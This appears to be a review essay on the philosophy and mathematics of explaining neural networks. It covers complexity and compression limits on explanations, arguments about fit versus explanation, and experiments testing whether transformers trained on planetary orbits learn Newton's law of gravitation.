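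The proofs rely on the fact that networks can reproduce any logic circuit, using units that act as logical operations. For inputs of 0 or 1, the unit R(1 − x) computes "not x" and R(x + y − 1) computes "x and y". A question about a network can therefore amount to an arbitrarily difficult logical puzzle. Depth adds to the difficulty. Barceló and colleagues proved that, for networks whose weights have limited precision and under a standard assumption in complexity theory, finding a minimum change is harder with 36 layers than with 6.

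These results rule out a method that is fast for every network, but a network trained on photographs or weather records need not resemble the ones in the proofs. Barceló and colleagues list this focus on the worst case among their limitations. Computational difficulty is also an imperfect measure of readability. A person can easily follow a small decision tree, yet finding smallest sufficient reasons is NP-complete for trees in general.

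The difficulty also depends on whether the question is about a single decision or the model's average behaviour. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) count a set of inputs as an explanation if it settles the output with a chosen probability, rather than always. Finding such a set from which nothing can be removed is NP-hard for a single decision, even when the model is a decision tree. The same task takes polynomial time for behaviour averaged over a fixed dataset, even when the model is a neural network.

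Averaging over cases makes it easier to find the inputs that matter, as a model with two inputs shows. The model outputs yes unless the first input is 1 and the second is 0, and all four combinations are equally likely. When both inputs are 1, the output is yes, and a random case has a 75% chance of the same output. Fixing the first input at 1 lowers that chance to 50%, and fixing the second as well raises it to 100%. Because fixing one more input can lower the chance, a search that removes inputs one at a time can stop too early. Averaged over all four cases, the chance rises from 62.5% to 75% to 100%. Bassan and colleagues proved that such averages never fall when inputs are added, so a search that uses them avoids this problem. The resulting explanation identifies which inputs matter across the dataset, but not how the network uses them or what it does with unfamiliar cases.

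### Why a short explanation must be inexact

Another argument concerns program length rather than computing time. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, K(f), is the length of the shortest program that computes it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function g that stands in for the model f. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g must differ from f on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not exceed K(g) by more than that constant.

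The theorem does not limit how rare or how small the differences are. It would hold even if an explanation failed on only one input in a billion. Rao also argues that for a randomly chosen yes-or-no function, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This claim is too strong, because an explanation could store 60% of the table and give whichever answer is more common among the rest, and it would be wrong on at most 20% of the inputs. Rao's counting argument works for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table. But networks that generalise well have learned regularities, so random functions are a poor guide to them.

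K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, not the size of the file that holds the weights. A very short program computes the sawtooth with half a million teeth by applying the tent function twenty times. Rao proves that functions with short programs have equally short exact explanations. Nobody can calculate K(f) for a large trained network, because no general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity.

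Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring the network's accuracy into the argument. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output to any precision. Anyone with such an explanation can encode the correct output compactly by giving short codes to the outputs that the network considers likely. The explanation and the code together describe the output, so they cannot be shorter than its shortest possible description. Leaving out small terms, the inequality is

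average code length + average length of explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct output, given the input

The better a network predicts the correct outputs, the fewer bits are needed to encode them with its help. If the outputs take 1,000 bits to describe on their own and 200 with an accurate network's predictions, a completely faithful explanation of the network needs about 800 bits. Suzuki and Wang conclude that when a network performs well on a complex task, no explanation of it can be both short and completely faithful. The result matters only for outputs that are complex but predictable. A record of 1,000 coin tosses also takes about 1,000 bits, but even the best model cannot shorten it, and "each toss is fifty-fifty" explains that model completely.

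Suzuki and Wang still recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and they leave open how much an explanation could gain by being slightly unfaithful. An explanation can also be exact within a limited range. For example, the small network's first formula is exact for every day on which only unit A is active. Good explanations in science normally omit whatever is irrelevant to the question.

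### The case for a theory of deep learning

Simon and colleagues offer the fullest reply to pessimism about understanding networks, arguing that the main obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. Researchers can record every weight, activity and error at every step of training, and can repeat an experiment with one thing changed. Few sciences have such access to what they study. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, and Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning to describe averages and totals in the same way. Such a theory would aim to be accurate for typical networks, so worst-case results like those of Barceló and colleagues would not rule it out.

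One of their examples concerns the size of the training steps. Suppose the error near the bottom of a valley is ½hw², where w is the distance from the bottom and h is the curvature. The slope is hw, so a step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηh)w. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots and lands farther from the bottom than it started. In image networks trained on all the examples at every step, the largest curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays close to that value. With a learning rate of 0.01, one can therefore predict a curvature of about 200 without examining any individual weight. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can now largely explain why the curvature stops there, but not why it rises.

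Theory has also helped engineers by showing how to adjust training settings for networks of different widths. This came from analysis of very wide networks. Engineers can now tune the learning rate on a small network, which takes less compute, and reuse it on a large one.

Simon and colleagues also point to similarities between networks with different designs. Different kinds of image generators can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Internal representations also tend to become more alike as networks grow and improve, although how alike they are depends on how researchers measure it. If different networks share a structure, a theory might describe it without treating each network separately.

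Nguyen is more cautious. Networks have up to trillions of weights in deeply nested functions, and real data rarely satisfy the assumptions that make the mathematics manageable. Most known regularities hold only in closely related settings, unlike the law of gravity, which describes both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that no theory can yet predict, across realistic settings, how quickly error will fall as networks grow. They answer critics who point to decades without a theory by arguing that today's large networks are recent and that major sciences also took decades to develop.

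Even a successful theory of training would not explain what a particular unit or direction represents. Simon and colleagues expect that explanation to come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal parts and steps of trained networks. They also leave open whether training favours simple functions in some precise sense, perhaps measured by Kolmogorov complexity. If it does, trained networks may compute much simpler functions than their size suggests, and Rao's theorem would be less of an obstacle to explanations that are both short and exact.

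## Why is a close fit not yet an explanation?

Two arguments aim to show that a network can match its data closely without having captured what produced them. The first, the argument from flexibility, relies on how easily networks fit data of any kind. Psychologists developed it in the late 1980s and the 1990s, when they debated whether neural networks, then usually called connectionist models, could serve as theories of the mind. In a newer argument, Beisbart allows that a network may predict correctly and asks whether the inference behind the prediction explains anything.

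### The argument from flexibility

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A good fit supports a theory only to the extent that the theory could have failed to fit.
2. A large enough network can fit practically any data.
3. Therefore the good fit of such a network is weak evidence for it as a theory.

Roberts and Pashler defend the first premise in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000). They argue that a reader who sees a good fit still needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and whether the theory could have fitted every plausible result. They found no theory in the history of psychology that rested mainly on good fits and led to demonstrable progress.

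A close fit is weaker evidence for a theory that could have fit many other outcomes. Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. Theory A allows two of them, theory B allows all ten, and under each theory the allowed outcomes are equally likely. If one of A's two outcomes occurs, both theories fit perfectly. But that outcome had a probability of 1/2 under A and only 1/10 under B, the same as under a blind guess, so the result multiplies the odds in favour of A over B by five.

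Measurement error makes a close fit even less informative. *When a good fit can be bad* (Pitt and Myung, 2002) accepts that the best-fitting model would be the natural choice if data were free of error, but data on people and animals never are. Five noisy measurements of a straight-line relation will rarely lie exactly on a line. A polynomial of degree four can pass through all five, so it fits better than the line, even though the line is closer to the process that produced the data.

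The universal approximation theorems and the networks of Zhang and colleagues that fitted random labels both support the second premise. The psychologist Dominic Massaro had already made the point in 1988, and he restated it in *Connectionist Models of Speech Perception* (1991) alongside an experiment on Mandarin, in which a syllable's vowel and tone both affect which word it is. Six native speakers heard 49 sounds, which combined seven steps between two vowels with seven steps between two tones, and identified each as one of four words. Massaro compared their answers with the predictions of a network that had no hidden layer and added the evidence from the vowel to the evidence from the tone. The network failed badly because it could not give any word a probability above one half.

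A simplified version shows where this limit comes from. Each word gets one point if its vowel matches the sound and another if its tone does. For a perfectly clear sound, the four words score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The correct word has two of the four points, so its probability is one half, although a listener would be almost certain of it. Massaro's own model multiplies the evidence instead, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the correct word has a probability of one. His model fitted the listeners' answers reasonably well.

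An experiment could show that the simple network was wrong. Massaro argues that networks with hidden units are "superpowerful" because they can predict both results that occur and results that never do. If he is right, no experiment could count against them. The psychologist Michael McCloskey likewise concluded, in *Networks and Theories* (1991), that networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they may help people develop theories.

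Green, in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* (1998), examines a network's parts rather than its overall fit. Each gene in Mendel's theory accounts for a particular trait, which is the reason for including it. Nobody can give such a reason for unit 123 of a network, and the network would probably work just as well without it. If a network with 326 units reproduces a mental ability, that does not confirm that 326 units govern the ability, because 325 might have done equally well. Green imagines a historian who simulates political revolutions with a network that has 72 hidden units. The simulation works very well, but the historian has learned little about revolutions unless someone can work out what the hidden units correspond to. A modeller could reply that only the network's general design matters, but Green considers that claim too weak to have much scientific value, because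 few results could refute it.

### Predictions that can fail

The flexibility argument applies to a family of networks, whereas a trained network is one member of that family, with fixed weights and one definite output for each input. The small forecasting network's first prediction, for example, was wrong by one degree. The networks that fitted random labels perfectly did no better than guessing on new images. Flexibility therefore does not guarantee success on new cases, and such success is much better evidence than a fit to the training data.

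A close fit is evidence that the learned function matches the relation between inputs and outputs in cases like those tested, but it does not show why the relation holds. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives three possible reasons for a network's accuracy: it may have identified a real causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or an accident of its training data. Testing on new data can expose many accidents, but a stable correlation holds up as well as a cause does. The link between asthma and survival from pneumonia, for example, would still hold in new data until doctors changed the treatment.

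Neuroscientists use a more demanding test, in which they train a network on a task such as recognising objects, without using any brain recordings, and then compare its units with brain activity. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, deny that such networks are mere curve-fits. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, describe studies of vision, hearing and language in which networks that performed better on their tasks also tended to match brain recordings better. The ability to fit labelled photographs does not by itself account for this match. But the comparison also involves fitting, since researchers use a small amount of brain data to find the weighted sums of units that best match the recordings. Untrained networks with random weights also often match well above chance, though usually less closely than trained ones.

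Cao and Yamins explain the match by a *contravariance principle*, according to which harder tasks have fewer solutions, and any two of those solutions are likely to be more alike. If they are right, the second premise of the flexibility argument is misleading for hard tasks. A large family of networks may be able to fit anything and still contain few ways of doing a hard task.

Yamins and Nayebi prove versions of this principle for idealised networks. They call two networks *weakly aligned* at a layer if a linear formula, which may include constants, converts the weighted sums in one network's layer into those in the other's. They are *strongly aligned* if the units themselves correspond one to one, apart from differences of scale. A ReLU unit counts as *used* if the inputs for the task switch it both on and off and the next layer gives it a weight other than zero. Let m be the smallest number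 of used units in a layer that allows a network of the given design to perform the task well enough. If two networks are weakly aligned at that layer and at the next, and the first has d units there, then

share of the first network's units with a counterpart in the second ≥ m/d

If the task needs at least 80 used units and the layer has 100, at least 80% of the layer's units have a counterpart in the other network. The proof relies on the bend that each used ReLU unit produces where its weighted sum crosses zero. A linear conversion cannot remove a bend, so it can work both before and after the activation function only if the bends of the two networks coincide.

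A further theorem requires weak alignment only at the last layer. If both networks are minimal, which roughly means that no unit in a layer is redundant, strong alignment extends back through the earlier layers. There are exceptions, but weights chosen at random would have zero probability of producing one. Trained weights are not random, however, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training avoids the exceptions and whether real networks and brains are minimal. Minimality is a demanding assumption for networks with far more weights than training examples.

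The principle also suits brains better than most other things scientists study. An animal and an image network both have to recognise objects, so the difficulty of the task constrains both. A weather network, however, performs a task that the atmosphere does not, which is forecasting. If every good weather network arrived at the same solution, this would show what forecasting requires, but scientists would need further evidence to connect the solution with the causes of the weather.

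### A prediction as an argument

Beisbart's argument applies even to a network whose predictions are always correct. It concerns a "simple setting", in which a scientist trains an ordinary network without investing much knowledge of the subject, obtains a prediction and wants to know why the predicted event happens. Beisbart treats the prediction as the conclusion of an argument. For the small forecasting network, where x is today's figure and y is yesterday's, the argument is:

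- **(i)** Today is 4 degrees above the seasonal normal and yesterday was 2 degrees above.
- **(d)** Tomorrow's figure depends on x and y as the network's function specifies: 0.8 × max(0, x − 0.5y) + 0.5 × max(0, y − x).
- **(r)** Therefore tomorrow will be 2.4 degrees above normal.

Premise (i) comes from the input. Premise (d) is the assumption that the world follows the function the network has learned. The argument would have the same form for the networks of Weyn and colleagues, although (i) would describe the atmosphere at two times and (d) would contain a function with 2.7 million weights.

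To explain tomorrow's warmth, this argument would also have to contain a law, cause or mechanism, or follow a pattern that unifies many phenomena. Premise (d) does not obviously supply any of these. It is not a known law or a direct consequence of one. It connects yesterday's temperature with tomorrow's, but it describes no process in the atmosphere, and we cannot tell from it whether one influences the other or both depend on something else, such as a slow-moving mass of warm air.

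Nor does (d) unify much. The networks of Weyn and colleagues handle a wide range of starting conditions, but there is no reason to think they could predict anything except the weather. The Navier–Stokes equations, by contrast, describe how fluids move in the atmosphere and in completely different systems. Every network's prediction follows the same pattern, from (i) and (d) to (r), but Beisbart considers this similarity too superficial to count as unification.

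A network could still contain an explanation. Premise (d) might break down into simpler assumptions, one of which states a law or describes a mechanism. Beisbart says that a network *contains* an explanation if a proper account of what it does would include such an assumption. But training and running a network successfully does not show whether it contains an explanation. To find out, someone would have to describe how it works in terms of air, heat and moisture, whereas the usual descriptions are in terms of units and weights.

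A physics-based simulation fares better because its programmers wrote an approximation of the Navier–Stokes equations into the code, so they can state at least one law among the premises of its predictions. This holds even if the simulation is highly opaque in Humphreys's sense. Beisbart argues that building a simulation usually requires knowledge of laws or causes, so somebody involved has that knowledge even if the person running the simulation cannot explain its results. He contrasts this with neural networks, which people can train on a subject that nobody can yet explain.

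Using a forecasting network to explain a thunderstorm raises an additional problem. The network outputs a long list of numbers in which a storm appears as a pattern, and many different lists would contain a storm. An argument for one exact list therefore includes much that is irrelevant to why there is a storm at all. This problem does not arise for a network that outputs the label "thunderstorm", and Beisbart's case does not depend on it.

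### The conditions for understanding

Even if a network contains an explanation of a phenomenon, a scientist may not understand that phenomenon. Beisbart draws on several philosophical accounts to set out five conditions for understanding why something happens. The conditions are modelled on the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

| Condition | What it requires | What the scientist in the simple setting has |
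|---|---|---|
| Explanation | An argument with a law, cause, mechanism or unifying pattern, and without irrelevant information | An argument that may or may not contain these |
| Correctness | The explanation is true, or at least fits the data in central respects | Evidence that the network's outputs are correct |
| Acceptance | The scientist accepts the explanation | Acceptance of (d), or a belief that some explanation lies within it |
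| Ability | The scientist can draw conclusions from the explanation, including about altered cases | The ability to run the network on altered inputs |
| Justification | The scientist has good reasons to accept the explanation | A record of successful predictions |

Uncertainty about the first condition undermines the others. A scientist who cannot state an explanation cannot accept it, except in the weak sense that someone can trust a friend to know where a party is without knowing the address. A good record justifies belief in (d), but (d) is not known to explain anything. Scientists have more evidence if the network uses quantities they already know to be causes. In the best-known case, researchers built much of Newtonian mechanics into the design of a network trained on planetary orbits. Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out".

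Even if a scientist found an explanation inside the network, it might describe only how the phenomenon could come about, not how it actually does. Scientists who use simulations face the same problem.

Beisbart doubts that experience with a network, or experimenting on it, is enough to meet the condition of ability, because the conclusions do not come from an explanation that the scientist knows. A forecaster who has run a network thousands of times might learn to anticipate which inputs lead to a storm, and anyone with access to the network can change an input, run it again and see how the forecast changes. The experienced forecaster may understand how things in the atmosphere are connected, but not why a particular storm occurs.

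Beisbart also objects that someone who has to consult the network does not understand the phenomenon on their own, but at most together with the computer. This point is less convincing, since meteorologists also rely on computers to work out what the Navier–Stokes equations imply. But meteorologists can state the equations and reason roughly from them without a computer, and this difference is more important. Even if someone extracted an explanation from a network, it might have too many parameters for such reasoning.

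### What the weights stand for

Beisbart reports a stronger claim by the philosopher Florian Boge, who argues that a network's variables and parameters lack content about the system it predicts. On this view, a network is an instrument for prediction and does not explain. By contrast, the equation for a mass bouncing on a spring has one parameter that represents the spring's stiffness and another that represents friction, so a physicist can reason about what more friction would do. The small forecasting network has a weight of −0.5 on yesterday's temperature, but nobody chose that number to represent anything about the air, and the forecast does not depend on anyone interpreting it.

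Boge distinguishes two dimensions of opacity. People may not know *how* a network learns and computes, or *what* it has learned, meaning which properties of the data its success depends on. Researchers can make progress on either without the other. The discovery that curvature settles near 2/η during training concerns how networks learn, regardless of what their images show. The physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2018) studied what networks had learned about simulated particle collisions, without examining any weights. They adjusted the data so that one quantity, such as the mass of a hypothetical new particle, no longer helped to identify the collisions that produced the particle. In one version of the test, a network still did better than chance without the mass. When the researchers also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew off, the network did no better than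 chance.

A large simulation can be as hard to follow step by step as a network, but its programmers decided what its variables represent, so the question of what it has learned does not arise in the same way. The second kind of opacity therefore bears more directly on explaining the phenomenon.

Beisbart agrees that people most easily interpret a network's parts as units and connections, but does not think this rules out explanatory information. A part can acquire a role that nobody gave it, as the units that respond to curves in InceptionV1 did. Boge's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that a network explains, but it does not prove that a network cannot explain. Boge suggests that scientists could gain understanding by interpreting the inputs and outputs, establishing what the network represents, and connecting this to underlying mechanisms. Beisbart adds that the network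 must use the represented information to make its predictions.

Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026), asks whether networks represent the systems they predict. Philosophers often hold that a model teaches us about the world because it represents part of it, as a map represents a town. On what Kieval calls *substantive* views, representation is a relation, such as similarity, that users establish by matching parts of the model to parts of its target. People who use ordinary networks draw conclusions about the world from the output without doing this matching.

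*Deflationary* views require only a practice that justifies drawing conclusions about the target from the model, not a special relation between the two. Kieval considers a version by Khalifa, Millson and Risjord with five requirements. Users must derive a claim from the model, interpret the model's elements using what they know about the target, show that the model is relevant to their question, justify their measurements, and have no evidence that defeats the conclusion. Users of ordinary networks can meet most of these requirements, but they do not interpret the network's elements. Philosophers could drop that requirement, but then almost any inference from one thing to another might count as representation.

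Kieval proposes looking at the network's design. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is designed to favour estimated distances between amino acids that obey the triangle inequality. If one amino acid is 5 units from a second, and the second is 4 units from a third, then the first and third can be at most 9 units apart. Kieval calls such design choices *indirect characterization*. They use knowledge of the target to limit what the network can learn, which gives scientists some reason to think that it tracks real structure, even if they cannot read its internal representations. A general-purpose design applied with little regard to the subject gives them much less reason to think so.

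On this account, whether a network represents something depends on how people build the network as well as how well it predicts. But representing something is not enough to explain it. The triangle inequality holds for any three points in space, so building it into a network rules out impossible shapes but doesn't identify the forces that fold a protein.

### Objections

Some philosophers hold that there are several irreducible kinds of explanation, so one could propose that networks offer a new kind. Beisbart cites a precedent in Epstein and Axtell, who suggested in 1996 that people might one day take a request to explain something as a request to simulate it. Beisbart replies that this would add a kind of explanation unnecessarily and erase the difference between explaining something and reproducing it. For example, a lookup table of the past century's temperatures reproduces every heatwave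 without explaining any of them. Anyone who proposes a new kind of explanation has to say what a network provides that the table does not. They could point to accurate prediction of new cases, but the correlation between asthma and survival provides that too.

A more familiar idea is that networks explain the way scientific models do. Many models explain even though they are simplified or partly false. Beisbart asks in response what a network models. It could be a crude model of brain tissue or human learning, but neither would help explain the weather. It could also be a model of patterns in data, but such models generally don't explain the patterns. A bell curve may fit the distribution of people's heights very well without showing why heights vary.

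This reply does not work where the target is a brain. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) sets out the standards that philosophers of neuroscience have proposed for explanatory models. Carl Craver and David Kaplan required such a model to describe, at least partly, the mechanism behind a phenomenon and not only its inputs and outputs. Cao and Yamins later relaxed this requirement so that a model could leave out detail and differ from the brain in its internal structure. Their example is a deep network model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. Yamins and Nayebi report that early layers of such networks best match early visual areas, and later layers best match later areas. A match in the order of processing is evidence about the mechanism as well as its output.

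Cao and Yamins also question whether anyone needs to interpret such a network unit by unit. They think a system is intelligible to people who understand what its behaviour depends on. A scientist might therefore explain a brain area's responses by pointing to the task the animal has to perform and the limits under which its brain developed. Chirimuuta is less optimistic, and argues in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* that the models that predict neural activity most accurately give scientists less understanding of it.

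The optimists still do not treat accurate prediction as enough to explain the visual system. According to *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, they also claim that some of the network's structure accurately represents that system. That is the kind of evidence Beisbart asks for, so vision is more an exception to the usual situation than a counterexample to the argument.

The last objection is that sufficiently broad success would be a miracle unless the network tracked real laws or causes. Beisbart does not reject this reasoning in principle, but he thinks it does not suit current networks, which typically have a narrow range of applications and may succeed by using correlations. That fairly describes a weather network but is less true of large language models, which answer questions on almost any subject. However, their training texts contain many explanations that people wrote, so their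 breadth is poor evidence that prediction alone leads to explanations.

*The Predictive-Causal Gap* (2026) gives evidence that prediction can lead away from causes. It reports on 2,695 network configurations trained to predict simple simulated systems with linear rules and random noise. The internal summaries that predicted best tracked the environment instead of the system the networks were meant to model.

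Suppose a system and its surroundings are each described by one number with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. At each step the system keeps 20% of its value, the surroundings keep 90% of theirs, and independent noise makes up the rest of the variance. A network can store only one of the two current values and must use it to predict both next values. If it stores the system's value, the average squared errors add up to 0.96 + 1 = 1.96. If it stores the value of the surroundings, the total is 1 + 0.19 = 1.19, so the network predicts better when it discards all information about the system.

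Such results show that the best predictor does not always capture the causes of what it predicts. A network might still have to capture causes to succeed across very different conditions, including ones in which someone had altered the system. Even then, its success would not show which causes it had captured or in what form. Scientists would still have to find the explanation inside the network and understand it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that attempts to do this rest on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise.

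## Does a network that predicts orbits contain the law of gravitation?

Planetary orbits are a good test of whether a network can contain an explanation that nobody gave it, because scientists already know the explanation. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one of its two focal points. This predicts positions very well but doesn't show why orbits have that shape. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force:

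F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

Kepler's and Newton's accounts suggest different ways to forecast a planet's position. Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of r = 1, in units where its acceleration towards the sun is 1/r², and an astronomer records its position every 0.2 units of time. A forecast based on Newton's account can start from the last two positions, (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Without any force, the planet would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull shifts it inwards by about 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A forecast based on Kepler's account would fit an ellipse to many past positions and continue along it. Both methods forecast well, so we cannot tell from a network's accuracy which of them, if either,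 it has learned.

### Ten million simulated solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict orbits. Transformers are the type of network behind most large language models. The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a sun between half and five times as massive as ours.

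A transformer of this kind reads a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next one. To turn positions into tokens, the researchers divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins. The training set contained 20 billion tokens.

The transformer's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match to the true values and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A high R² is easy to get here, because a planet's last position is already a good guess at its next one. Judging by the errors that Vafa and colleagues report, a rule that repeats the last position would score about 0.998. But the transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this rule's, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

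### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues examined the network's inductive bias, or how it extends limited data, to find out what it had learned besides positions. Their *inductive bias probe* fine-tunes the network, or continues its training, on a small set of examples from a new task. It then checks whether the network extends those examples in a way consistent with the true description of the world.

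In a simpler case, a walker starts at the first of five positions in a row and can step right, step left or stay. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at the second position. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on a few labelled sequences. If the network labels new sequences by their final position, it will give these two the same label. The probe measures how consistently a network treats sequences alike when they end in the same position, and how well it separates sequences that end in different ones. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

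A transformer trained on such walks always predicted a legal next step but scored only 0.48 and 0.68. An older recurrent design, which updates an internal summary after each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Another experiment used networks trained on the board game Othello. When one was fine-tuned to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong, yet the wrong board allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. From training on legal moves, the network had learned little about the board beyond what it needed to choose a legal move.

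For orbits, the true description consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which each output was a simple function of these quantities, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. They compared the copies with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true quantities directly. The copies did poorly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

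### Searching for the network's force law

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. They first gave it the true force for 1% of the observations of the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions.

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. If the forces at distances 1, 2 and 4 are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, the formula 1/r fits only the first, while 1/r² fits all three. Many longer formulas fit too, so the search also favours short ones. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes methods that fit the coefficients of a fixed list of terms, methods that build formulas by a process modelled on evolution, and methods that use properties such as symmetry to break the problem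 into parts. Vafa and colleagues used PySR, an evolutionary program, on five random samples of the network's predictions.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance, so moving the planet ten times farther away would not change the force. The oracle predicted by finding the two most similar known cases. The same search method recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples, so the method did not cause the failure.

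Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That may be too literal, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. If no short formula describes that function well, a search can easily return a different poor formula for each sample. On either reading, the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law.

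The comparison also favours the oracle because it received the planet's mass. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could not infer the mass from the positions. The researchers partly made up for this by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other. The formula for its force predictions was m₁/e^r, which decreases with distance but is still not Newton's law.

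Large language models had trouble with a similar task, although their training text includes a lot of physics. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions from an orbit and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models' estimates of the force at the other positions were mostly poor. Newer models have since replaced all three.

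### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the network's design, starting with the division of coordinates into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. The transformer represents each token by a list of 768 numbers, which are random at the start of training. The lists for two neighbouring bins therefore start out no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

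Liu and colleagues used a *linear probe* to test how well the network had learned a map of space. A linear probe records a network's internal numbers for many inputs and finds the weighted sum of them that best matches a known quantity, without changing the network. When they applied the probe to the token lists in the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, it recovered each coordinate with an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map cannot calculate gravity reliably, because gravity depends on distance, which depends on the coordinates.

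This can't be the whole explanation. The network predicted positions to within a small fraction of an orbit, so it must have distinguished nearby bins. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might have stored the map in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

Their own networks took coordinates as continuous numbers, which makes the map part of the input. At first, small errors built up when a network fed its predictions back in as inputs, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the networks to cope with these errors. With a suitable amount of noise, they predicted better than networks with tokens at every training set size tested.

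Even so, Liu and colleagues could not clearly read the forces from the network until they also shortened the context, the number of past positions available to it. They used linear probes to look for the force and for the geometry of the ellipse, including the lengths of its axes and the direction of its long axis.

| Positions in context | R² for force | R² for the ellipse | Error in predicted orbits |
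|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

Contexts of intermediate length gave intermediate results. Liu and colleagues call the network with the short context Newtonian and the one with the long context Keplerian.

The Keplerian network predicted better, which the researchers attribute to its greater resistance to noise. In the calculation at the start of this section, the forecast begins with twice the latest position minus the one before. If each position is off by 0.001, the forecast can be off by about 0.003. An ellipse fitted to a hundred positions averages out much of the error. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would therefore pick the Keplerian network, even though the force is harder to find in it.

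That choice would be reasonable for forecasting, because an ellipse exactly describes the orbit of one planet around one sun. Newton's law is the better explanation because it also applies to motion that isn't elliptical, such as that of three stars pulling on one another. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned a mechanism will do better in radically new situations, but their experiments do not test this.

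The short context also helps the network. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because, in Newton's mechanics, a planet's present position and velocity determine its next position, and the velocity can be calculated from two positions. But this is enough only if the sun's mass is known. In their simulations every sun had the same mass, so the force per unit of planetary mass depended on position alone. In the simulations of Vafa and colleagues the sun's mass varied tenfold, and a network would need at least a third position to estimate it. The result shows that a general-purpose network can learn to represent forces without being given the force law, but in a simpler setting than the original test.

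### Does fine-tuning erase the physics?

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call Vafa and colleagues' result the "starkest example" of the gap between prediction and explanation. They infer that the main obstacle is networks' frequent failure to learn real mechanisms, rather than the difficulty of interpreting them.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, dispute this reading of the orbit experiment. They repeated it and argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. When they left the trained network unchanged and applied a linear probe to one of its later layers, the probe's force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, on orbits unlike those in training. A linear probe applied to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's layers had made the force much easier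 to recover with a linear probe. After fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true values.

They also found that fine-tuning weakened the network's representation of speed and distance but barely changed its representation of mass. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every sun had the same mass. The narrow data could explain the poor results for our solar system, which has only one sun. It does not obviously explain the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues say that fine-tuning set contained suns of many different masses.

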